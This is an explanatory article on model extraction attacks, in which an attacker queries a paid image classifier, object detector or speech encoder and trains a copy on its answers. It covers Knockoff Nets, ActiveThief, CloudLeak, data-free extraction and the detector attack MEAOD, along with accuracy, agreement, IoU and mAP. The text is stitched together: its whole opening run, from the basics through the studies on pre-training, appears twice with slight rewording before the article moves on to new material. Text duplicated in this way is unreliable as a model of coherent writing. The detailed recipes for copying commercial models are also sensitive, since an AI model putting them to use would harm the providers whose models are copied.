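# Model extraction attacks on object detectors and self-supervised speech encoders: how far methods built for image classifiers carry over

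## Model extraction, object detectors and speech encoders: the basics

A model extraction attack, often called model stealing, copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on its outputs. The target is usually a paid prediction service. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft charge per query for predictions while keeping the model's architecture and weights (the numbers a network learns in training) private. A customer who stores enough inputs and outputs can use them as a labelled training set for a rival model.

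Researchers developed most of these attacks on image classifiers, which take a picture and return one category from a fixed list. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds in a picture, and a self-supervised speech encoder returns a long sequence of vectors describing a recording. Far fewer people have tried to copy detectors or speech encoders, so the vocabulary and most of the methods come from work on classifiers.

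### Copying a model through its interface

The model under attack is the victim model, and the attacker's copy is the substitute model. Papers also call the victim the "target", and the substitute the "surrogate", "student", "thief" or "knockoff".

The attacker starts by gathering inputs, say 50,000 photographs without labels. They send each photograph to the victim and store what comes back. Then they pick a network of their own and train it on the 50,000 pairs as if the victim's answers were correct labels. If f is the victim, f̂ the substitute and x₁ … xₙ the queries, training looks for the substitute weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

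Σᵢ L( f̂_θ(xᵢ), f(xᵢ) )

L is a loss, a number that grows as the substitute's answer gets further from the victim's. For classifiers it is commonly the cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the victim and the substitute give to category k. The loss doesn't use the photograph's true label, so the substitute is trained to copy the victim's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

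An attacker learns more from each query when the victim model returns more detail. For a picture of a husky, a label might be just "dog", while a full list of probabilities might put 0.70 on dog and 0.28 on wolf, which also shows the attacker what the victim nearly confused it with. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, reports that probabilities give better copies than labels, and that explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer, give better copies still. Training the copy is essentially knowledge distillation, a standard way to compress a large "teacher" network into a small "student". Unlike an attacker, someone who distils their own model normally has its training data and can look inside it.

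In a black-box attack the attacker sees only the victim model's outputs, while in a grey-box attack they also know something else, such as the model's architecture or the kind of data it was trained on. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge of that data: the attacker may have images from the same distribution as the training set, images from the same subject area, unrelated images, or no real images. In the last case the attacker generates images, and the attack is called data-free.

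The query budget is how much data the attacker may send to the model. Classifier and detector papers count it in images, and for speech encoders the natural unit is hours of audio. Most classifier experiments in the review used fewer than 50,000 queries, while data-free attacks usually needed millions. Real services can allow far fewer. In a survey of deployed models cited in the same review, the most common answer was that outsiders could not query the model at all, and the second most common was that access was unlimited. Some of the remaining models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries.

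### What counts as a copy

Functionality extraction trains a substitute to behave like the victim, whatever the substitute's weights are. Parameter extraction recovers the victim's own weights, either exactly or up to changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as reordering the units of a hidden layer. Everything described so far is functionality extraction.

A functional copy can be good in two different ways. Accuracy measures how often the substitute is right. On N test inputs with true labels yᵢ,

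accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Agreement measures how often the substitute gives the victim's answer, right or wrong:

agreement = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) ]

Many papers call agreement "fidelity".

A copy's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the victim. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained three victims on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and copied each one under 180 different attack set-ups. One victim, a mid-sized network called ResNet-34, classified 93.61% of the test images correctly. Its best copy classified 96.67% correctly but agreed with the victim on only 93.50%. That copy would suit someone who wants a working product, but it would be less useful for studying the victim's errors, because it reproduced 98.44% of the victim's correct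 answers and only 21.13% of its wrong ones.

If the victim's accuracy is a, and the substitute reproduces a share c of the victim's correct answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then their agreement is a·c + (1 − a)·w. Since w is usually small, agreement ends up close to the victim's accuracy or below it, and more accurate victims are easier to copy faithfully. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but agreement can slightly exceed it. A ResNet-34 substitute reached 91.95% agreement with a victim that was 91.76% accurate.

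### Four attacks on classifiers

Four methods from 2019 and 2020 are often the starting point for attacks on other kinds of model. They differ mainly in where the queries come from.

In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied four image classifiers by sending them random pictures unrelated to their tasks, drawn from two large public collections, ImageNet and OpenImages. The victims sorted general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of an eye disease. With 60,000 queries, the copies reached 0.81 to 0.96 of the victims' accuracy. Almost none of the 200 bird species had a counterpart among the categories of the query pictures, but the copy still scored 68.0% against the victim's 76.5%. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial image-analysis service, and put the cost of a reasonable copy at as little as $30.

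A figure like 0.81 is a score ratio, the substitute's test score divided by the victim's. Detector papers often call this ratio "fidelity" too, a looser sense of the word than agreement. A score ratio makes a copy look better than it is when the task is easy to get partly right by luck. The eye-disease victim scored 58.1% and its weakest copy from random queries scored 47.0%, a ratio of 0.81, but the test had five equally common categories, so blind guessing would have scored 20%. A second measure, the gap closed, is the substitute's gain from the queries divided by the gap between its score without any queries and the victim's score. Taking 20% as the starting score gives (47.0 − 20) / (58.1 − 20), or 0.71.

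Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the pictures adaptively. A small reinforcement-learning program kept a probability for each group of pictures and raised it when the victim's outputs for that group were confident or varied, or when the substitute failed to match them. When the pool contained the victim's own training images, adaptive selection needed only a sixth of the queries to match random selection for the bird classifier. With unrelated pictures the gains were mostly small, and adaptive selection from ImageNet did worse than random selection for the eye-disease classifier.

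ActiveThief (2020) selects queries using active learning, a way of choosing the next examples to label by how much the current model is likely to learn from them. The attacker trains a substitute on a first batch, uses it to rank the remaining images, sends the top-ranked ones to the victim and repeats. One ranking rule picks the images on which the substitute is least certain, measured by the entropy of its probabilities. Another, called k-center, spreads the queries out by picking images far from those already sent.

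CloudLeak, also from 2020, builds on the idea of adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a model change its answer. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, describe the method as perturbing unrelated pictures until the victim is as uncertain as possible. These pictures are near the decision boundary, the line where the victim switches from one category to another, so each answer gives more information about where that line runs. Zhu and colleagues object that the perturbations take time to compute and that the answers are often wrong or ambiguous, which makes them poor training data.

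Data-free extraction did away with real pictures. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, set two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise z into an image, and both the victim V and the substitute S classify it. The substitute trains to shrink the disagreement between their answers and the generator trains to enlarge it:

min over S, max over G, of the average over z of L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) )

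The generator keeps producing images that the substitute still gets wrong. Training the generator requires knowing how the victim's output changes when the image changes, which a black-box interface doesn't provide. Truong and colleagues estimate this by sending the same image twice, the second time with a tiny random change, and comparing the outputs. They found that this crude estimate was enough, and that the queries it saved were better used to train the substitute.

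Truong and colleagues' copy of a victim model trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, reached 0.99 of the victim's accuracy with 2 million queries. On CIFAR-10, their copy reached 0.92 with 20 million queries, about 400 for every image in the training set. The SVHN result is weaker evidence for the attack than it seems, because querying with pure noise reached 0.87 on the same task. The query counts also exclude queries used to tune the attack.

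Later measurements cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 result. Zhu and colleagues reran several attacks alongside their own method, E³. This method picks public ImageNet images whose category names resemble the victim's, and softens the victim's probabilities before training so that less likely categories carry more weight.

| Attack, as rerun by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Accuracy of copy, ResNet-18 victim (94.97%) | Accuracy of copy, ResNet-34 victim (95.94%) |
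|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, with images like the victim's training data | 50,000 | 91.56% | 91.28% |
| CloudLeak | 500,000 | 87.65% | 85.48% |
| Data-free extraction | 20 million | 40.61% | 31.18% |
| E³ | 100,000 | 94.37% | 94.01% |

Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1%, while the rerun got about 41%. The lower figure calls for some caution because the rerun comes from people with a competing attack. Truong and colleagues had also warned that their method seemed sensitive to its settings, and had themselves failed to reproduce the published accuracy of MAZE, a rival data-free attack, getting 45.6%. The safest reading is probably that generator-based attacks can work but are fragile, and that a set of ordinary public pictures is a much stronger baseline than the early papers suggested.

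### What recent studies find to matter

The early papers focused mostly on how to choose or generate queries. Studies from 2025 put more weight on what the attacker starts with, especially pre-training, in which the substitute model learns from a large public dataset before it is trained on any of the victim's outputs.

The CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues show how large the effect of pre-training can be when queries are scarce. With 1,000 queries to the same ResNet-34 victim, a small network trained from scratch reached 51.01% agreement, while a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet reached 82.50%. With 45,000 queries, agreement was 91.41% and 93.40%, respectively. The networks also differ in design, so not all of the gap at 1,000 queries is due to pre-training, but I expect most of it is.

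## Model extraction, object detectors and speech encoders: the basics

A model extraction attack, often called model stealing, copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on its outputs. The target is usually a paid prediction service. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell predictions by the query while keeping the model's architecture and weights (the numbers set during training) secret. A customer who stores enough inputs and outputs can use them as a labelled training set for a rival model.

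Researchers developed most model extraction attacks on image classifiers, which take a picture and return one category from a fixed list. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds in a picture, and a self-supervised speech encoder returns a long sequence of vectors that describe a recording. Far fewer people have tried to copy these models, so the vocabulary and most of the methods come from work on classifiers.

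### Copying a model through its interface

The model under attack is the victim model, and the attacker's copy is the substitute model. Other terms in the literature are "target" for the victim, and "surrogate", "student", "thief" or "knockoff" for the substitute.

The attacker starts by gathering inputs, say 50,000 photographs without labels. They send each photograph to the victim and store what comes back. Then they pick a network of their own and train it on the 50,000 pairs as if the victim's answers were correct labels. If f is the victim, f̂ the substitute and x₁ … xₙ the queries, training looks for the substitute weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

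Σᵢ L( f̂_θ(xᵢ), f(xᵢ) )

L is a loss, a number that grows as the two answers become more different. For classifiers it is commonly the cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the probability that the victim gives to category k and qₖ is the substitute's. The loss does not use the photograph's true label, so training pushes the substitute to copy the victim's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

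An attacker learns more from each query when the victim model returns more information. For a picture of a husky, the victim might return only the label "dog", or it might return a full list of probabilities, with 0.70 on dog and 0.28 on wolf, which also shows that it nearly chose wolf. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, reports that probabilities give better copies than labels, and that explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer, give better copies still. Training the copy is essentially knowledge distillation, a standard way to compress a large "teacher" network into a small "student", except that someone distilling their own model normally has its training data and can look inside it.

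In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the victim model's outputs. In a grey-box attack, they also know something else, such as the victim's architecture or the kind of data it was trained on. The review sorts attacks by whether the attacker has images from the same distribution as the victim's training set, images from the same subject area, unrelated images, or no real images. In the last case, the attack is called data-free and the attacker makes their own images.

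The query budget is how much data the attacker may send to the model. Classifier and detector papers count it in images, and for speech encoders the natural unit is hours of audio. Most classifier experiments in the review used fewer than 50,000 queries, while data-free attacks usually needed millions. Real services can allow far fewer. The review cites a survey of deployed models in which the most common answer was that outsiders could not query the model at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some of the remaining models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries.

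### What counts as a copy

Functionality extraction means training a substitute that behaves like the victim, whatever its weights are. Parameter extraction means recovering the victim's own weights, either exactly or up to changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as reordering the units of a hidden layer.

A functional copy can be good in two different ways. Accuracy measures how often the substitute is right. On N test inputs with true labels yᵢ,

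accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Agreement measures how often the substitute gives the victim's answer, right or wrong:

agreement = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) ]

Many papers call agreement "fidelity".

A copy's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the victim. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three victims on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and copied each under 180 attack set-ups. One victim, a mid-sized network called ResNet-34, was right on 93.61% of the test images. Its best copy was right on 96.67% but agreed with the victim on only 93.50%. That copy would suit someone who wants a working product, but it would be less useful for studying the victim's errors, because it reproduced 98.44% of the victim's correct answers and only 21.13%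 of its wrong ones.

If the victim's accuracy is a, and the substitute reproduces a share c of the victim's correct answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then agreement = a·c + (1 − a)·w. Since w is much smaller than c, agreement tends to be near the victim's accuracy or below it, and more accurate victims are easier to copy faithfully. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but agreement can slightly exceed it. A ResNet-34 substitute reached 91.95% agreement with a victim that was 91.76% accurate.

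### Four attacks on classifiers

Researchers later tried four classifier attacks from 2019 and 2020 on other kinds of model. They differ mainly in where the queries come from.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) copied image classifiers by querying them with pictures unrelated to their tasks. The four victims classified general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of an eye disease, and the queries were random pictures from two large public collections, ImageNet and OpenImages. With 60,000 queries, the copies reached 0.81 to 0.96 of the victims' accuracy. Almost none of the 200 bird species had a counterpart among the categories of the query pictures, but the bird copy trained on ImageNet pictures still scored 68.0% against the victim's 76.5%. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial image-analysis service, and put the cost of a reasonable copy at as little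 as $30.

Figures like 0.81 are score ratios, meaning the substitute's test score divided by the victim's. Detector papers often call this ratio "fidelity" too, though the word more strictly means agreement. A score ratio overstates a copy's success when guessing alone would earn part of the score. The eye-disease victim scored 58.1% and its weakest copy from random queries scored 47.0%, a ratio of 0.81. But blind guessing would have scored 20%, because the test had five equally common categories. A second measure, the gap closed, is the substitute's gain from the queries divided by the difference between the victim's score and the substitute's score without any queries. Taking 20% as the score without queries gives (47.0 − 20) / (58.1 − 20), or 0.71.

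Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the pictures adaptively. A small reinforcement-learning program kept a probability of choosing each group of pictures. It raised that probability when the victim gave confident or varied answers to pictures from the group, or answers that the substitute failed to match. When the pool included the victim's own training images, this saved many queries. On birds, it matched random selection with a sixth of the queries. With unrelated pictures it saved far fewer, and for the eye-disease victim, choosing adaptively from ImageNet did worse than choosing at random.

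ActiveThief (2020) chooses its queries by active learning, which selects the next examples to label by how much the current model is likely to learn from them. The attacker trains a substitute on a first batch, uses it to rank the remaining pictures, sends the best-ranked ones to the victim and repeats. One ranking rule favors pictures on which the substitute is least certain, measured by the entropy of its probabilities. Another, called k-center, spreads the queries out by picking pictures that lie far from those already sent.

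CloudLeak, also from 2020, altered its pictures to make adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a model change its answer. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, describe the method as perturbing unrelated pictures until the victim is as uncertain as possible. Such pictures sit near the decision boundary, the line where the victim switches from one category to another, so each answer reveals more about where that line runs. Zhu and colleagues object that the perturbations take time to compute and that the answers are often wrong or ambiguous, which makes them poor training data.

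Data-free extraction did away with real pictures. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, set two networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and both the victim V and the substitute S classify it. The substitute trains to shrink the disagreement between their answers and the generator trains to enlarge it:

min over S, max over G, of the average over z of L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) )

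The generator keeps producing images that the substitute still gets wrong. Training it requires knowing how the victim's answer changes when the image changes, which a black-box interface doesn't reveal. Truong and colleagues estimate this by sending the same image twice, the second time with a tiny random change, and comparing the answers. They found that this crude estimate was enough and that more careful ones mostly used up extra queries.

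Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to copy a victim model trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and the copy reached 0.99 times the victim's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their copy reached 0.92 times the victim's accuracy with 20 million queries, about 400 for every image in the training set. The SVHN result is less impressive because querying with pure noise was enough to reach 0.87. Their query counts leave out the queries used to tune the attack.

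Later measurements have been unfavourable to the CIFAR-10 result. Zhu and colleagues reran several attacks alongside their own method, E³. E³ picks public ImageNet pictures, favouring categories whose names resemble the victim's, and softens the victim's probabilities before training so that the less likely categories carry more weight.

| Attack, as rerun by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Accuracy of copy, ResNet-18 victim (94.97%) | Accuracy of copy, ResNet-34 victim (95.94%) |
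|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, with images like the victim's training data | 50,000 | 91.56% | 91.28% |
| CloudLeak | 500,000 | 87.65% | 85.48% |
| Data-free extraction | 20 million | 40.61% | 31.18% |
| E³ | 100,000 | 94.37% | 94.01% |

Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1%, whereas the rerun got about 41%. The rerun's figure calls for some caution because it comes from people with a competing attack, and Truong and colleagues had warned that their method seemed sensitive to its settings. They had also failed to reproduce the published accuracy of MAZE, a rival data-free attack, and got 45.6% from it. Generator-based attacks probably can work but are fragile, and ordinary public pictures are probably a stronger baseline than the early data-free work suggested. In E³, picking those pictures by category name beat picking them at random by only 0.37 percentage points.

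### What recent studies find to matter

The early papers mostly tried to improve how the attacker chooses or generates queries. Studies from 2025 focus more on what the attacker starts with, especially pre-training, in which the substitute learns from a large public dataset before it is trained on the victim's answers.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better*, a pre-trained network had a large advantage when queries were scarce. Against the same ResNet-34 victim, and with 1,000 queries, a small network trained from scratch reached 51.01% agreement, while a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet reached 82.50%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 91.41% and 93.40%. The networks differ in design as well as in pre-training, so the gap at 1,000 queries cannot be attributed to pre-training alone.

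Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, studied victims that were also built from a public pre-trained network. The attacker had 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a large pre-trained vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with about 300 million weights. When the victim was the same transformer with only its last layer retrained for CIFAR-10, the copy agreed with it on 94.28% of test images. When the victim was a ResNet-18 adapted in the same way, agreement was 73.20%. Raj and Varma conclude that building on a large public model makes a victim easier to steal.

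That comparison is confounded by accuracy, because the transformer victim was also far more accurate (97.61% against 80.74%) and accurate victims give higher agreement anyway. When Raj and Varma retrained every layer of the victims, the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-10, where agreement was 93.96% with a ResNet-34 victim and 91.06% with a mid-sized transformer. It remained on indoor scenes, where agreement was 41.42% with the ResNet-34 and 53.96% with the transformer. Their result about the attacker's model is easier to accept. For most victims, especially the larger ones, a strongly pre-trained transformer made a better substitute than a ResNet-34.

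Older papers often do not report what the substitute model started from. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, 29 of 47 classifier papers leave this out. Knockoff Nets reports that its substitutes started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so some of that early success with unrelated pictures may be due to pre-training.

An attacker's choice of data affects both how closely the substitute matches the victim and how accurately the attacker can measure that match. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 substitute on 45,000 images of the victim's subject area made with a public image generator. The substitute agreed with one victim on 97.50% of held-out artificial images but only 74.00% of real test images. Training on real images from the same subject area, which were harder than the victim's own training set, raised agreement on the real test images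 to 91.76%, and the attacker's check on held-out data underestimated this agreement.

The same experiments used far fewer queries than earlier data-free attacks. With artificial pictures and active learning, the substitute reached 78.55% agreement with a ResNet-34 victim that returned only labels, using 10,000 queries. Earlier data-free attacks on label-only victims had reached accuracies of up to about 88%, but with 8 million queries. Active learning added 3 to 5 points at 10,000 queries but was unreliable at 1,000 and 5,000, perhaps because the substitute was still too poor to be a good guide to which pictures would help. The attack was data-free only in a loose sense, since both the image generator and the substitute had been pretrained on huge numbers of real pictures.

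### How lopsided the evidence is

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with methods for stealing the behaviour of models. Of these, 47 present attacks on image classifiers. The rest cover text classifiers, large language models, graph networks, recommender systems, driving systems and others, and Oliynyk and colleagues judge them too scattered to support general conclusions about method. They cite one example of an attack on object detectors and one on image encoders. Their list of fields includes no speech models.

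Even within the 47, the coverage is narrow. In 38 of them, the victim is trained on CIFAR-10. The review divides the attacker's possible knowledge into 24 combinations of data, architecture and type of answer, and a quarter of these have no paper. So evidence that a method works on classifiers is often evidence about small images in ten categories, with one label or one short list of probabilities per image.

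### Object detectors

For each object it finds in an image, an object detector returns a bounding box, a category and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. The box is a rectangle given by four numbers. The number of objects returned varies from image to image: a street scene may produce thirty and an empty wall none.

Researchers compare two boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high around a dog, and the true box is the same size but lies 20 pixels further right. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together the boxes cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

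Many detectors first produce many overlapping candidate boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates before the service returns its results. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same category whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, often around 0.5, and repeats with the boxes that are left. If the two dog boxes above were both candidates, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, NMS would keep only the first. An attacker who queries the service sees only the remaining boxes. Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.

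The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For each category, the evaluator sorts the detector's boxes by confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of that category reaches a set threshold and no earlier box has been matched to that object. Going down the list, the evaluator tracks precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, if there are two dogs and three boxes, of which the first and third are correct, the detector finds one dog at a precision of 1 and the other at a precision of 2/3. Each dog adds 0.5 to recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all categories.

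mAP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while mAP50:95 averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The misplaced dog box, at 0.67, passes the four lowest thresholds and fails the other six. So a substitute that finds the right objects but places their boxes imprecisely can score well on mAP50 and poorly on mAP50:95.

### Self-supervised speech encoders

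A self-supervised speech encoder learns from recordings without transcripts or other labels, and turns speech into vectors that other programs can use. HuBERT, which Meta released in 2021, trains by hiding stretches of audio and predicting which of a few hundred automatically found groups of sounds each hidden moment belongs to. Microsoft's WavLM, from the same year, trains in much the same way, but with noise or a second voice mixed into the input. To predict well, the network has to learn a lot about how speech works. Developers then build transcription, speaker recognition and other applications on top of it.

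HuBERT and WavLM split audio into frames, one for every 20 milliseconds, and output a representation of each, a vector that describes that moment in its context. In the base versions, each vector has 768 numbers. A ten-second clip yields about 500 vectors, or about 384,000 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 classifier returns at most ten. Unlike a category probability, the individual numbers in a speech vector have no meaning of their own.

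The frames pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base versions, and each layer produces its own representations. Earlier layers tend to hold more about the sound and the speaker, and later ones more about what the speaker is pronouncing, so different layers suit different uses. An interface may return only the last layer's representations or those of every layer, which changes the data the attacker can train on.

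An encoder's outputs can't be marked right or wrong on their own, so testers measure how well they support other tasks. The usual test suite is SUPERB, from 2021, which covers ten tasks, including speech recognition, keyword spotting, speaker identification and emotion recognition. For each task, the tester freezes the encoder, trains a small network on a weighted mix of its layers and records the score. To evaluate a copy, the tester repeats the process with the substitute encoder and compares its scores with the victim's, task by task. Some tasks report accuracy and others an error rate, so a higher score is not always better.

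## What a detector's answer reveals and how a copy is trained on it

An attacker who queries an object detector receives a short list of boxes, a tiny fraction of what the network computed. The amount discarded is easiest to see in YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors whose output format is public.

### From 8,400 candidates to a short list

Suppose someone sends a 640-by-640-pixel street photograph to a YOLO detector that detects the 80 categories of COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday pictures. The photograph shows a car, two pedestrians walking close together, a distant fire hydrant and a mannequin in a shop window.

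The network divides the picture into grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells and predicts one box per cell. This gives 8,400 candidates, the number that Ultralytics, the company behind several recent YOLO versions, documents for the raw output. Each candidate has four numbers for the box and one score for each of 80 categories, so the raw output contains 8,400 × 84 = 705,600 numbers.

The confidence threshold is applied first. Its default in Ultralytics software is 0.25, which removes every candidate whose best score is lower, including nearly all of those on road and sky. If the network gave the hydrant 0.20, the hydrant is removed too. NMS then removes duplicates. Of perhaps 25 candidates around the car, it keeps the most confident one. The pedestrians' boxes overlap with an IoU of, say, 0.55, which is above the default NMS threshold of 0.5, so NMS deletes the second pedestrian as a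 duplicate of the first. The mannequin, scored 0.35 as a person, stays in the output.

The caller receives three rows, one each for a car, a person, and a mannequin mislabeled as a person. Each row has four numbers for the box, a category and a confidence, so 705,600 numbers have been reduced to 18.

No single NMS setting works for every image. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains that suppression must be wide enough to remove every duplicate but narrow enough to keep neighbouring objects, and that these requirements conflict in crowded scenes. *Object detection*, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service, says the service usually misses objects packed closely together, such as a stack of plates, and objects that fill less than 5% of the image. Microsoft doesn't give a cause, but NMS would make a detector miss closely packed objects.

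A service's confidence threshold also removes more boxes than the settings that give a detector its best test score. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023), YOLOv8 reached its best average precision with a confidence threshold of 0.001 and an NMS threshold of 0.7. That score includes many low-confidence boxes that a service with a threshold of 0.25 never returns.

### Why the attacker can't match probabilities

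If a classifier scores a husky 0.70 for dog and 0.28 for wolf, a detector's output row for the same husky gives only "dog, 0.70". The attacker also learns nothing about regions where the detector almost found an object.

A detector occasionally returns a second guess at an object's category. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) usually runs separately for each category, so two categories for one object can both survive if both score above the threshold. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Detect multiple objects* lists the same box twice, as a bicycle wheel with a score of 0.896 and as a tire with a score of 0.559.

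Someone who distils their own detector has far more information than an attacker because they can see its output before any filtering. They can therefore use existing methods, which, according to *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (2021), train the student to match the teacher's internal features or its boxes, confidences and class probabilities. An attacker's three rows don't show which candidates produced them, and the substitute may not even have the same number of candidates.

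Raw output is noisy, though. *Object detection at 200 Frames Per Second* (2018) notes that a YOLO teacher also predicts boxes on empty background, so it scales the distillation loss by the teacher's objectness, a score for whether a candidate box contains any object. The service's confidence threshold crudely removes some of these background boxes for the attacker.

### Training on the victim's boxes

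Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, an attack built for detectors, conclude that because of NMS the attacker can train the substitute only with the loss function that comes with its architecture. The attacker saves the victim's rows as annotation files, as if a person had drawn the boxes, and runs the ordinary training program. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) do this in *SODM*, another attack on detectors, storing the victim's answers in the format of the public benchmark VOC.

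For each picture, the training program matches some of the substitute's candidates to the boxes in the file and treats all the others as background. In outline, the loss is:

loss = Σ over matched candidates (category error + box error) + Σ over unmatched candidates (penalty for any category score above 0)

A few candidates per object fall into the first sum and thousands into the second. This works well with careful human labels, but the victim's labels contain two kinds of mistake, which Li and colleagues call redundant and missing annotations. The mannequin's box is redundant because that region should be background. The boxes for the hydrant and the second pedestrian are missing.

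A missing box actively harms the substitute because of the second sum. Suppose the substitute has learned something about hydrants from other pictures and gives the hydrant in this one a score of 0.6. No box in the file matches its prediction, so the prediction counts as background. A common penalty for a background prediction with score s is −ln(1 − s), here −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and training pushes the score down. If the victim had returned the box, the category error would have been −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and training would have pushed the score up. The victim gave the hydrant a score of 0.20, but without the box the substitute is trained toward a score of 0.

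The victim's list left out the hydrant, so a copy that also leaves it out agrees with the victim but gets a lower mAP against the human labels, which include it.

### Pictures that return nothing

Orekondy and colleagues could copy a bird classifier using random pictures because a classifier has to divide its probability among its categories whatever the picture shows. Even a photograph of a teapot gets a probability for each kind of bird. A detector, however, can give every candidate a low score and return an empty list. Google Cloud's sample code prints "No objects found." in this case.

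Li and colleagues regard this as a basic property of detectors and a limitation of their own attack, which needs real pictures from roughly the victim's domain. The confidence threshold causes the empty lists. Li and colleagues partly blame NMS, but NMS always keeps the most confident box, so it can't empty a list that had any boxes in it.

An empty answer is almost useless as training data. The attacker learns that no candidate reached the threshold, and the substitute gets another 8,400 background examples, though ordinary pictures already provide more of these than it needs.

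The restriction is looser for some victims than for others. Random web photographs often contain people, cars and chairs, so a detector of everyday objects would respond to many of them, while a detector of traffic signs or X-ray findings would return nothing for most of them. If the caller can lower the confidence threshold to zero, even an unrelated picture might return a few low-confidence boxes. MEAOD discards such boxes, so its results don't show whether they would be useful.

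### Two repairs in MEAOD

MEAOD collects images by active learning and web search, and then tries to clean the labels. It first deals with redundant boxes by discarding any whose confidence falls below a threshold. Each category has its own threshold, which rises with the number of boxes the victim has returned for that category. This makes sense when some categories are plentiful and others rare, because an attacker with 20,000 cars can discard the doubtful ones, but one with 300 hydrants needs nearly all of them.

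Stricter filtering removes unwanted boxes but can also remove correct ones. Raising the threshold for people to 0.4 would remove the box around the mannequin, which scored 0.35. It would also remove the box around a real person half hidden behind a van who scored 0.35, and the training program would then treat that person as background.

The second repair looks for missing objects, using the partly trained substitute. The attacker runs it on the same picture at several sizes. A real object should turn up in the same place each time, while a false alarm often appears at one size and vanishes at another. For a detected box o, Li and colleagues define the scale consistency

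C(o) = minᵢ maxⱼ IoU(o, oᵢʲ)

where oᵢʲ is the j-th box that the substitute finds at the i-th size. The inner maximum picks the box at that size which fits o best. The outer minimum then takes the worst of these best fits.

Suppose the substitute finds the hydrant at the normal size and the attacker checks two other sizes. At the smaller size there are three boxes, whose IoUs with the hydrant's box are 0.82, 0.10 and 0, so the best is 0.82. At the larger size there are two, with IoUs of 0.64 and 0.05, so the best is 0.64. C(o) is the smaller of these two best values, 0.64. The attacker adds the hydrant to the labels if C(o) exceeds a chosen threshold θᵤ, which it does at θᵤ = 0.6 but not at 0.7.

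Because C(o) takes the minimum, an object that fits perfectly at two sizes but is absent at a third scores 0, whereas an average would give it 0.67. The formula compares only positions, although Li and colleagues motivate it by objects that keep both their position and their category across sizes.

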